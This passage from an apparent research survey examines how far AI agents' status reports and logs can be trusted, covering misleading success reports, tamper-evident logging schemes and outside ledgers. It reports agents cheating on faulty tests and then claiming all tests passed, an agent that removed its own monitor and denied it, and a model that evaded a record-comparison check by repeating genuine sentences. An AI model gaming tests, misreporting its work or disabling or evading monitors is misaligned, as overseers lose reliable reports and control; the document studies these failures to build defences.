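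The narrow definition helps explain why these rates are lower than the 37% in SWE-chat. Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence, whereas Wang and colleagues required a contradiction. A later failure on unfamiliar cases did not make a report count as false either. The newly built agents averaged only 11.2 points out of 100 on such cases, so a report that no record contradicts can still come with an agent that barely works.

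Wang and colleagues also examined what the delivered agents reported when they ran. In tasks that added features to an existing agent, 33 runs delivered an agent, and the researchers tested each one on six cases. In 13 of the 33, the agent reported at least one outcome that conflicted with its effect log (its list of the changes it had made), its output or the resulting state. A false report in one of the six cases was enough to count the run, so this figure is not comparable with the 6 in 42.

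One of these agents reported that it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, but the test environment had recorded no such change and an expected file was missing. Wang and colleagues note that a "completed" entry in an effect log does not show that the workspace reached the intended state. A checker who compared the agent's report only with such a log could find that the two agreed.

### True statements that mislead

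A report can mislead without containing a false sentence. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. In each task, one test contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that passing every test was the condition for acceptance. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote a program that passed the faulty test.

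In one episode, Gemini 3.6 Flash was writing a function to compute factorials. A faulty test expected 100 for the factorial of 5, which is 120, and the model set out to make the function return 100 for that input. It then reported that all tests passed. The tests did pass, but a developer would take the report to mean that the function worked.

Seven models produced 840 episodes, of which 467 involved cheating. Two language models judged the reports from those 467, and a label counted only if both assigned it. They agreed that 101 reports (22%) described the rule-breaking code as compliant with the specification and that 142 (30%) clearly explained the conflict. The rest were silent or partly disclosed the problem, or the judges disagreed about them. Gemini 3.6 Flash accounts for 64 of the 101. Among the other models' cheating episodes, the share is about 11%. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 episodes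 but never described its rule-breaking code as compliant. Two Claude models never cheated.

This part of the study was exploratory. Ozer and Nti designed the coding after reading the transcripts, and one of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models under study. The original instructions left the agents to decide which goal came first. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the specification took priority and inviting the agent to report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further episodes, and agents reported the conflict in 279 of them. A developer who states the priority clearly can therefore remove one cause of misleading reports, but only for conflicts she foresees.

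*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a case from outside these experiments. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent on an internal coding job had removed its own monitor and then told the programmer it had not.

### What a status report is still good for

Admissions of failure deserve more trust than claims of success. All nine unsupported final reports in AgentSWE claimed completion, whereas the records contradicted none of the 21 that acknowledged partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, finding none contradicted is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. But the pattern makes sense if an agent gains more from seeming to succeed than from seeming to fail, since its admissions are then against its interest.

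An admission can be useful even when the work behind it is poor. In OverclaimBench, agents that disclosed an incomplete review missed 76.8% of the planted defects, more than agents that falsely claimed a complete one, but readers of the disclosures at least knew that the review needed finishing. A developer who penalises every admission may therefore teach agents to withhold the most reliable part of their reports.

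Specific statements help locate faults, even when they are wrong. The developer whose to-do list had supposedly grown from 6 to 14 asked how that could have happened, and the agent counted the files again and corrected the total. If the agent had reported only that it had updated the list, the developer would have had no odd number to question.

A checker can also use a good report to decide what to test. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. For the plugin, the agent could have reported that startup with a mock client took 19 milliseconds and that startup with the real program remained untested. The user would then have known to try the real program next. An agent can avoid false claims by claiming almost nothing, so Yang and colleagues suggest that evaluators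 distinguish an accurate report from an excessively cautious one.

If the checker has the agent's transcript, software can compare the report with it. Yang and colleagues built such a tool, FaithDetector, on top of GPT-6 Astra. In their test, it flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and passed about 98% of the faithful ones. A faithful claim was therefore about 7.5 times as likely to pass as an unfaithful one (0.98/0.13), which makes a pass much stronger evidence than the report alone. But the test left out claims that the researchers could not resolve. And because the tool compares the report only with the transcript, not with the system itself, it will pass an error that appears in both.

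### Querying the end state

The more direct remedy is to check the outcome in the place where it should now exist. One of the SWE-chat developers had asked an agent to update a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes into a project) that conflicted with the project's current code. The agent merged the changes on its own machine, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result to the project's main repository and reported "Done". But the pull request took its code from the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project.

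Neither the tests nor the successful upload could reveal the mistake, because the work was real but had gone to the wrong repository. The developer discovered the mistake by looking at the pull request, which still showed conflicts. The agent tried another upload, saw that the pull request had not changed, and eventually found the error. After it sent the merged code to the fork, a final check showed the right version in the pull request and no conflicts.

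A checker can do this routinely. She first restates "Done" as a claim that the latest version in the pull request is the one the agent merged and that it has no conflicts with the project. She then asks the service that hosts the pull request for that version's identifier. In Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, the identifier is a hash that covers the contents, so she can compare it with the merged version's identifier. If they differ, the merged version has not reached the pull request, whatever the agent reported. The query takes seconds and would have exposed the mistake before anyone relied on the report.

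She should run the query herself or use a program that the agent doesn't control. If the agent runs it and relays the answer, she has only another status report. She also needs to query the right place at the right time. After a deployment, for example, she should wait until the new version has started, then query the production service to see which version is running. A customer who distrusts the whole company needs a source outside it.

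The answer covers only what she asked. A pull request can have the right version and no conflicts but still contain a bug. The plugin in the earlier example needed testing with the real program. Ozer and Nti likewise recommend running tests that the agent has not seen.

Some claims cannot be checked against a system's end state. In OverclaimBench, agents made claims about reading files. Reading a file does not change it, so inspecting the files afterwards could not have verified those claims. Smyth and colleagues could identify the false ones only because they had recorded every tool call and result as the agents worked.

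## Logs sealed by their own writer

A recording made while an agent works can establish what the agent read only if nobody has edited the recording since. A plain log, which software writes line by line to an ordinary file, can't guarantee this, because anyone who can write to the file can change a line. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta et al., 2020) mentions penetration-testing tools that let an intruder take full control of a machine and wipe the related logs with a single command. It also cites reports that 72% of specialists who respond to break-ins have encountered tampered logs.

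A writer's seal is a hash chain, authentication code or signature that a log's writer computes over the entries to make later edits detectable. Cryptographers have been improving these seals since the 1990s, but most of the improvements protect an honest writer against an intruder, not a checker against a dishonest writer.

### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, the writer stores a hash h_i beside each entry e_i:

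h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

Here H is a hash function, || joins two strings end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and every entry before it.

The effect is easy to follow by hand with a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. (Unlike a real hash function, this one makes it easy to find two inputs with the same hash.) Suppose a firm logs payments of 40, 75 and 20, starting from a hash of 0. The first hash is 40, and the second is 55, the last two digits of 7 × 40 + 75 = 355.

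| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Payment after rewriting | Hash after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 75 | 55 | 15 | 95 |
| 3 | 20 | 05 | 20 | 85 |

First, suppose an outsider changes the 75 to 15 and leaves the hashes alone. The checker recomputes the second hash and gets 95, but she finds 55 in the file, so she knows the log has changed.

Now suppose the firm itself makes the same change and recomputes the hashes that follow. The file contains 40, 95 and 85. Every hash matches its entry, and the checker finds nothing wrong.

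She can catch the firm if she wrote down the last hash, 05, before the change. The rewritten log's last hash is 85, so it can't be the log she saw earlier. Depositing a log's current hash with an outside party to allow this check is called anchoring. She can tell from the one saved hash that something changed, but not which entry.

A chain also doesn't show whether someone has deleted entries from its end, which is called a truncation attack. If the firm deletes the third payment, the file contains the hashes 40 and 55, exactly as a complete log of two payments would. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) states the general rule that every prefix of a valid chain is also a valid chain. To detect truncation, the checker needs the latest hash or the number of entries from a source the writer can't change.

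BioFirewall is a program that screens AI-generated plans for editing human genomes and keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. In the current release, one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the chain therefore catches accidental damage and tampering by people without special privileges, but not a rewrite by the administrator. The verifier can accept a hash and an entry count from outside, but the release includes no outside store to supply them.

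### Adding a secret key

Recomputing an ordinary hash chain requires no secret, so an intruder who can write to the file can do it as easily as the firm can. A keyed chain replaces the hash with a message authentication code under a secret key K:

t_i = MAC_K(t_{i−1} || e_i)

Sealing a log with a secret key exposes tampering by an intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key. It does not expose tampering by the writer, who needs the key to make each new entry, or by an intruder who takes over the machine where the key is stored.

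Perfect detection rates in tests of sealed records often depend on keeping the key from the attacker. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a signed record for cases where an AI agent has halted and a person must decide whether it may continue. The software assembles the evidence, and the person adds a decision and signs both. Fernandez tried nine attacks on each of 200 records, and the verifier detected all 1,800.

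Five of the attacks changed a field in the evidence. Two replaced the signature, one with random bytes and the other with a signature made with an unregistered key. Another named a different approver, and the last presented a record after its time limit had passed. None of the simulated attackers held a registered approver's key, and Fernandez treats stolen keys as outside the design's scope. The result is good evidence that the verifier works as designed, but it isn't evidence of how the system would handle an attacker who has a valid key.

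Fernandez also tested a version that requires signatures from two approvers. It accepted none of 2,000 attempts by an attacker with one key. This helps against one stolen key or one dishonest approver, but it helps less if both approvers work for the audited firm and do what their manager asks.

### Keys that the writer erases

An intruder who takes over a machine can usually find its current key. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity, the property that such an intruder cannot alter earlier log entries without detection. The machine achieves this by repeatedly changing its key and erasing the old ones. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) proposed a similar system that also used a hash chain.

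Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, set out the steps of the Schneier-Kelsey scheme. The logging machine first agrees a secret key, A_0, with a trusted server elsewhere. For each entry M_i, it computes a hash and a code:

Y_i = H(M_i || Y_{i−1})

Z_i = MAC_{A_i}(Y_i)

It then puts A_i through a one-way function to get the next key, A_{i+1}, and erases A_i. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The server still has A_0, so it can compute every later key and check every code.

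Suppose an intruder takes over as the machine is about to write entry 500 and finds the key A_500. The intruder can compute all later keys, so they can write whatever they like from then on with valid codes. But they can't recover A_499 or any earlier key, so if they change entry 300, they can't produce a valid code for it.

Forward security therefore protects only the entries written before the compromise. Paccagnella and colleagues explain that no seal can protect later entries, because an intruder with full control of a machine also controls which events it logs.

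The protection depends on the machine having erased its old keys. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) state in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that their own system assumes nobody can recover a secret once the machine overwrites it. That is reasonable for an intruder who breaks in on day 90. But a dishonest operator can copy A_0 on the first day, compute every key from it and rewrite any entry with a valid code. Forward security can therefore help a firm protect its logs from intruders, but it gives very little assurance to a regulator who suspects the firm.

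### Two attacks on the Schneier-Kelsey scheme

Ma and Tsudik identified two weaknesses in the scheme even against intruders. One is truncation, in which the intruder deletes entries from the end of the log. An intruder most wants to remove the last entries before the takeover, because they record how it happened. Deleting them requires no forgery, and the server won't notice unless it knows how many entries there should be. It can't work out that number from the time, because machines log events at irregular intervals.

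Ma and Tsudik call the other weakness delayed detection. Suppose the machine has sent the server everything up to entry 400 when the intruder takes over at entry 500. The intruder changes entries 401 to 499 and recomputes their hashes, but can't produce the matching codes, so the old ones stay in place. From entry 500 onwards, the intruder has the keys and writes valid codes.

An auditor then copies the log at entry 600. She checks the hash chain herself but doesn't have the keys, so she sends the last hash and the last code to the server. The intruder made that code with a valid key, so the server confirms it and the auditor accepts a falsified log. The server detects the changes only when it receives the full log and checks the code on every entry.

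*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used public-key cryptography to separate writing a log from verifying it. An auditor can then check the log without asking a server, which prevents the delayed-detection attack, but Ma and Tsudik found that an intruder could still cut entries off the end. Their solution combines the codes or signatures for all entries into one running value and erases the individual ones. To cut off the last ten entries, an intruder would have to remove those entries' codes or signatures from the running value, which is infeasible once the individual ones are erased. Paccagnella and colleagues report that later research showed some schemes based on such running signatures to be insecure.

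### Sealing entries fast enough

Modern operating systems can generate hundreds of thousands of loggable events a second, and for a long time sealing was too slow to keep up. Custos, which Paccagnella and colleagues presented in 2020, reduced the work per event to a single hash update. The update runs inside an enclave, a protected area of the processor that the operating system cannot read. The enclave also holds the signing key and signs the accumulated hash only when another machine asks for an audit.

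Each update took a median of 0.92 microseconds, so Paccagnella and colleagues calculated a maximum of 1,086,956 events a second. The same calculation gave 1,266 for SGX-Log, an earlier system that also used an enclave. Both figures are upper limits based on the time for one step, not rates sustained by a whole machine. In tests, Custos slowed ordinary applications by 1.3% to 6.4% compared with unsealed logging.

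The machines in a Custos network can audit one another and keep copies of one another's logs. In a test with 100 machines, Paccagnella and colleagues replayed an attack in which an intruder entered through the Firefox browser, gained full control and erased the logs. The next audit detected the erasure three seconds later. Other machines had already copied everything except the last two seconds of the logs, but those two seconds included the record of how the intruder had gained full control.

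Custos protects an event only once it reaches the enclave. Many logging systems queue events first, and Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues describe later work by Paccagnella's team showing that an attacker can alter the queue before the system processes it. That team built KennyLoggings, which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and computes a code for each event as it occurs. But KennyLoggings stores the codes unencrypted beside the log, so an intruder can restore an old code and delete the entries after it.

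QuickLog2, another successor, keeps one running code for a whole batch of entries. This saves space, but a failed check doesn't show which entry changed. Nitro, by Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, also keeps a running code but occasionally stores an encrypted copy of it, so an auditor can narrow down where the tampering happened. In its designers' own stress tests, Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems.

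In the same tests, the other systems lost between 31% and 98% of events under heavy load, even without tampering, whereas Nitro lost almost none. If a system drops an event before sealing it, the seal on the remaining log is still valid. A checker who relies on a sealed log should therefore find out whether the logger drops events under heavy load, especially since an attacker may be able to create that load.

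### Proving that a log has only grown

Hash chains are slow to check. A checker who has only the final hash must recompute nearly all of a million-entry chain to confirm that entry 10 belongs to it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), replaced the chain with a form of Merkle tree. They assumed that the party keeping the log was untrusted, and that auditors would regularly challenge it to prove that logged entries were still present and that the current log was consistent with earlier versions.

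An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is still in the log. It works like the earlier proof for record 3 in a tree of eight.

A consistency proof shows that today's log extends an earlier one. Suppose the checker saved the root when the log had four records, and the log now has eight. The new root should be the hash of the old root joined to the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The writer supplies that combined hash, and the checker appends it to the root she saved, hashes the result and compares it with the new root. If the writer has changed, removed or reordered any of the first four records, the values won't match.

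The proof is longer when the earlier log didn't fill exactly half of the tree, but it grows only with the logarithm of the log's size. Crosby and Wallach's implementation handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second. As with any Merkle tree, auditors must save earlier roots for the protection to work, and here they must also request the proofs.

### Forked logs and outside anchors

A dishonest writer can also keep two logs. Suppose a firm shows its regulator a log in which a manager approved a transfer, and shows its customer a log in which nobody did. The two logs share their early entries and then diverge, or fork. Each is internally valid and can keep growing with correct consistency proofs. Showing different logs to different readers is called equivocation, and neither reader can detect it alone. If the regulator and the customer compare roots, they will discover it immediately,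 and if the firm signed both roots, they can prove it to others.

An outside timestamp does not solve this problem, because the firm can get timestamps for both versions of the log and show each reader whichever version suits the firm. A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the time, which proves only that a particular version existed by then. To expose a fork, the log's root hash has to be published where both readers will look and where the firm can't post two roots for the same period unnoticed.

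Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, use a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, for this purpose. Their recorder writes a structured entry for each action an AI agent takes and links the entries in a hash chain. It also groups every 100 entries into an epoch and builds a Merkle tree over them. Each epoch's root, M_t, is hashed with the value for the previous epoch:

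R_t = H(M_t || R_{t−1})

The recorder publishes only R_t, so the contents of the log stay private. If someone later deletes an entire epoch, the next published value will be inconsistent with the one before the gap.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. They repeated this for four kinds of attack and added the layers of protection one at a time:

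| Attack | No chain | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that the chain detected changes at nine positions out of ten. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. It detected the other edits and deletions only because the simulated attacker didn't recompute the later hashes. An attacker who recomputed them, as the firm did with its three payments, would have avoided detection at every position.

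The Merkle tree's 100% depends on a similar condition. The tree caught a change to the final entry because the recorder had already stored that entry's hash in it. An intruder who controlled the machine could also recompute the tree, unless a copy of its root was already stored elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that at least one of three conditions must hold: the anchored roots are intact, the verifiers' keys and any outside monitors are uncompromised, or a copy of the log exists elsewhere. They also state that detecting truncation after a compromise requires such a copy.

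The figures for forks are the most useful for an audit, because a fork is an attack by the party that keeps the log. The checks detected all ten forks with an anchor and none without one. But the verifier already knew which anchors belonged to the original log. An operator could publish each branch under a different identity and give each reader the identity that matched her branch. To prevent this, the readers have to agree on one identity from a source they share.

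Frequent anchoring is fairly cheap. Using measurements from a test network and assumed prices, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries in epochs of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a public blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent takes one action a second, an intruder can still rewrite up to 100 seconds of entries not yet anchored. Reducing the epoch to ten entries cuts this gap to ten seconds and raises the estimate for the low-cost network to $22.95. The operator can also widen the gap by delaying its anchors, so someone has to watch for late ones.

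Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties that never agreed on a neutral third party. If two companies have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping authority or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler. The public blockchain holds only a hash, so nobody can recover the entries from it if the operator loses or withholds them.

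### Certificate Transparency

The best-known deployed system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. If a certification authority issues a certificate for a bank's website to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the bank. Before the logs existed, the bank might never have found out. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that the logs use the Merkle trees that Crosby and Wallach described.

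When an authority issues a certificate, someone, usually the authority, submits it to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time. The website presents these promises with its certificate, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a new certificate that lacks them. Anyone can read the logs, so the bank, or a monitoring service it pays, can look for certificates in its name that it never requested.

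A log's operator may also be dishonest, but the design makes several kinds of cheating detectable. If the operator signs a promise to include a certificate and then leaves it out, the signed promise is evidence against the operator. If the operator changes or removes an old entry, it can no longer produce a valid consistency proof for anyone who saved an earlier root. The operator could still show the bank one tree and a browser another, and the original 2013 specification did not specify how readers should compare what they had seen.

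One solution is to use independent witnesses, each of which stores the last root it saw from a log. A witness signs a new root only if it comes with a valid proof that it is consistent with the stored one. If readers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed, the log's operator can't maintain two histories unless some witnesses cooperate. The protection therefore depends on who runs the witnesses, and those run by the operator itself would add almost none.

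### False entries and missing events

A seal preserves whatever the writer wrote, including false statements. In the *Hearsay* study, the agent's own harness, which runs the agent and writes its log, also computed the log's hash chain, and the chain verified on all 28 false records. Fernandez's signed approvals have the same limitation. The signer relies on evidence assembled by the software, including its measure of how far the agent's behaviour has drifted. If the software understates the drift, the signer may approve a resumption they would otherwise have refused, and the signature will still be valid. Certificate Transparency logs also accept certificates issued to the wrong person, and someone who knows the facts has to notice the error.

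A seal also can't cover an event that the writer never recorded. The completeness corollary of Zhao and colleagues (2026) implies that outside anchors and witnesses don't help. Numbering the entries doesn't either, because the writer numbers only what it writes. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of Agent Flight Recorder. If an agent acts through a route that bypasses the recorder, or if someone suppresses an event before the recorder seals the epoch, the log shows no gap.

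Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because browsers that require the signed promises reject unlogged certificates. This gives even a dishonest authority a reason to submit its certificates, which the Merkle tree alone would not do. A firm could do something similar with its agent's emails by having the mail gateway reject any message that arrives without proof of a log entry. The gateway would also have to compare the entry with the message, or the agent could log one email and send another.

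## A second record kept outside the system

A mail gateway that carries every external email can reject unlogged messages and also keep its own record of what passed through. A checker can then compare that record with the agent's log.

An outside record works only if the observer sits at a point the system can't avoid. An AI agent has two such points. The harness must exchange messages with the language model, and it must start programs and change files to have any effect on the world. An observer at both points can record most of what matters without relying on the harness.

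The checker has to compare the two records in both directions. Suppose the outside record contains messages A, B, C and D, while the harness's record contains A, C′, D and E:

- only in the outside record: B, C
- only in the harness's record: C′, E

The harness omitted B, which passed the observer but is missing from the harness's record. It invented E, which the observer never recorded. C and C′ occupy the same place in the sequence, so the harness changed one into the other. A checker needs to look for both missing and extra messages to find B and E.

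### PeerReview and accountable virtual machines

The method grew out of work on networks whose machines belong to different owners. In 2007 Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel presented a system called PeerReview. Each machine logs every message it sends or receives and, as in their earlier design, signs hashes of its log as it runs. In each exchange, it gives its partner one of these signed hashes, called an authenticator, which the partner can use to expose later changes to the log. An auditor can replay the log on a known-good copy of the software to check whether the machine behaved correctly.

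PeerReview required programmers to modify each application's source code. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, removed this requirement by running the software inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer. In their example, Alice depends on software that runs on Bob's machine:

1. A monitor on Bob's machine logs every message. It also logs any other input that could affect the outcome, such as the exact point in the program at which a hardware signal arrived.
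2. The monitor attaches an authenticator to each outgoing message, and Alice saves it.
3. To audit Bob, Alice requests the log and checks it against her authenticators.
4. She starts her own copy of the software from the same initial state, feeds it the logged inputs at the same points, and compares its output with the messages in the log.

Any difference is a fault. Alice can give the log and the authenticators to a third party, who can repeat the audit without trusting her or Bob.

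Alice doesn't need to trust the monitor either, although Bob controls it. If he edits the log, it won't match her authenticators, so a log that matches contains the messages his machine really sent. Haeberlen and colleagues define a machine as faulty if no correct run of the software could have sent those messages, so replaying a faulty machine's log must fail whatever inputs Bob recorded.

"Accountable Virtual Machines" tested its design on Counterstrike, an online shooting game. It examined 26 cheats downloaded from discussion forums and found that a player had to install each one inside the virtual machine, so a replay on a clean copy would expose all 26. For at least four of them, detection doesn't depend on how the cheat works. For example, no correct run of the game lets a player with ten rounds fire eleven shots. Logging and virtualization together reduced the game's frame rate by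 13%.

The other 22 cheats are detectable only in their current form. An aimbot, which aims the player's weapon automatically, could run outside the virtual machine and send false inputs to the virtual machine's USB port. The monitor would log them as ordinary inputs, and the replay would reproduce them. Alice's authenticators cover only what crossed the network, so she has to trust Bob's log for everything that reached his machine another way. Replay also can't reveal a bug in the software, since her copy has the same bug.

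An auditor can seldom replay an AI agent's whole run, because the language model may answer the same request differently each time and its owner may not release a copy. The auditor can compare two records without rerunning anything.

### The records that agent frameworks keep

*Hearsay* examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had an append-only log, in one case with a checksum, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen had nothing similar. A language model judged each framework and had to cite the file and line behind its verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no qualifying record. Human annotators re-judged a sample of the audit's other verdicts, but none of these. The audit could cover only published code, so it excluded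 products such as Claude Code.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their logs in a simple file, which malicious tools can overwrite. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), agents also resume a saved session without checking its integrity, so a forged entry reaches the model as a message from the user. Someone who edits a saved session can therefore change what the agent does next as well as what an auditor later believes.

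The 28 false records mentioned earlier, which all passed the harness's own hash-chain check, came from aider, a coding harness that the *Hearsay* team had modified to falsify its records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In the other 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had not written, stating that every test had passed. The team also kept a record outside the harness, which they called the ledger. It contained the 14 missing replies and none of the invented paragraphs, so comparing it with the false records exposed all 28.

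The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call (a request to run a command or use a tool) per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. The saved record omits both the reply and the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved records. The gaps affected 19 of the runs, and the records of those runs all looked complete.

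The team found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent. Most harness records are therefore probably adequate, but a reader who has only the record can't tell which ones are not.

### Readers without a second record

A record can be useful even if nobody can verify it. Three language models identified the fault an agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs when given the harness's records, and in at most 17% when given only the final code.

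The same models did much worse at spotting alterations. In separate sessions, they read the altered and original copies of the 115 records that the panel of twenty annotators had judged. Each altered copy had one item removed, rewritten or added. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a verdict of "unaltered".

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered | Likelihood ratio of "unaltered" |
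|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 1.4 |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five originals. An auditor who relied on it would spend much of her time investigating unaltered records. Claude caught between 44% and 53% of alterations, whether they were small or large.

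Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the team asked Claude directly whether aider's records were faithful, it labeled 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek labeled 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both models did better on records with an invented paragraph, and Claude flagged all 14. But when the team asked Claude only what had happened in those runs, it quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's report every time.

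The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. For each answer, they had to quote supporting passages and label them as corroborated or resting only on the agent's words. The share they called corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share the team's mechanical rules found. An auditor who asks a model for its sources should therefore check who wrote each one.

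### Testing the two-way comparison

On the ledger's model side, a logging proxy (a program that relays traffic and keeps a copy) records every request and reply. On its environment side, another program records each process the harness starts and each file that changes. The entries form a hash chain with outside timestamps. Software splits the harness's record into separate items, such as one reply or one tool output, and looks for each in the ledger. It then searches the harness's record for each message in the ledger.

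A fair test has to resemble an audit, in which the checker has a single unfamiliar record and no clean copy of it. The comparison detected 109 of 115 altered records from runs with a DeepSeek model: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications.

The false-alarm rate in this test is disputable because it depends on which text the rules exempt. Some exemptions are needed, since a harness legitimately records some text that never crosses an observation point. The comparison flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exemptions the team had named in advance, and one when it used the full list. Most of the 37 were flagged because a harness records the final tool output of a run but never sends it back to the model. The team had exempted this output for one record format and extended the exemption to two more after reading the records. The lower figure is too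 favourable because the team partly fitted the list to the test data.

A later test avoids this problem. The team fixed every rule and exemption before running three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 SWE-agent records, but those calls really were missing. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the team compared 199 unaltered records from this test and the previous one with ledgers from other runs, and the software flagged all 199. When the team later tested two more harnesses under the same rules, the comparison found 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms.

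The comparison missed 2 of 66 alterations and cleared every honest record, so a clean result is about 33 times as likely for an honest record as for an altered one. It would raise a checker's odds that a record is unaltered from 4:1 to 132:1. A verdict of "unaltered" from Claude would raise them only to about 7:1. However, the script that made these alterations wasn't designed to evade the rules.

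The team tested deliberate evasion by giving a DeepSeek model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asking it to add one fabrication to each of 100 records without being detected. The rules caught all 65 fabrications that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record, because they checked only whether a sentence was in the ledger, not how many times. A harness could therefore falsify a record by copying a true statement that the tests passed and inserting it after an earlier run in which they failed. A clean result would be almost no evidence against tampering by someone who knew this trick.

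A stricter rule lets each ledger entry account for only one item in the harness's record. After one repair, it caught all 50 attempts in the second half of the experiment, even though the attacking model had information about the change. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, where the original rule had flagged none.

### When the model receives the same falsehood

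The model side of the ledger contains what the harness sent, which may be false. In 14 runs, *Hearsay* used a harness modified to replace a failing test's output with a pass before either the model or the harness's record received it. The harness then sent the false result to the model, so the ledger contained it too, and comparing messages would have found no discrepancy.

The environment side's ledger recorded each program's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, which is normally zero if it succeeded. In 11 of the 14 runs, the test failed and the harness rewrote the result. Comparing the two records exposed the falsehood in all 11, because the ledger contained a nonzero exit code for a test the harness had recorded as passing. The same comparison raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

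An untrained reading of the ledger can make a judgment less accurate. In two of the modified runs, the agent never fixed the fault. Claude judged both correctly from the harness's record alone but changed its answer to "fixed" when it also had the ledger, which repeated the false test results. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why a checker should compare the records mechanically before anyone interprets them.

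### An operator who owns both records

The ledger is independent of the harness but not of the operator, which runs both. In the *Hearsay* design, the harness can't write to the ledger and can reach the model only through the logging proxy. During the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, no connection succeeded by any other route. But the operator owns the ledger's database and can remove its protections, so the operator could rewrite both records to agree.

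The company that provides the model receives every request and produces every reply, so it may hold a copy that the operator can't change. The team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. The team also repeated the comparison using the provider's copies instead of the ledger and got the same findings. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, although all of those matched.

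This check covers only the model side. The provider has no record of exit codes, so an operator who rewrote the record of a failed test could rewrite the matching exit code too. The check also depends on the provider being a separate party. When an AI company investigates its own agents running on its own model, all of these records belong to the audited party.

One remedy within a firm is to give the ledger to people who don't run the agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites NIST's controls for dividing duties between people and for protecting audit information from unauthorised modification or deletion. Like the firm's separate email logs, these measures may satisfy a manager but not a regulator who distrusts the whole firm.

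### Judges that read what the agent can edit

Many developers have a language model judge an agent's work. If the judge reads files that the agent can edit, the agent may be able to change the verdict. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) compared such files with a record the agent could not reach. Each agent worked in a sealed container with no network access. A program outside the container signed a log of every tool call, and the operating system counted any attempts to use the network.

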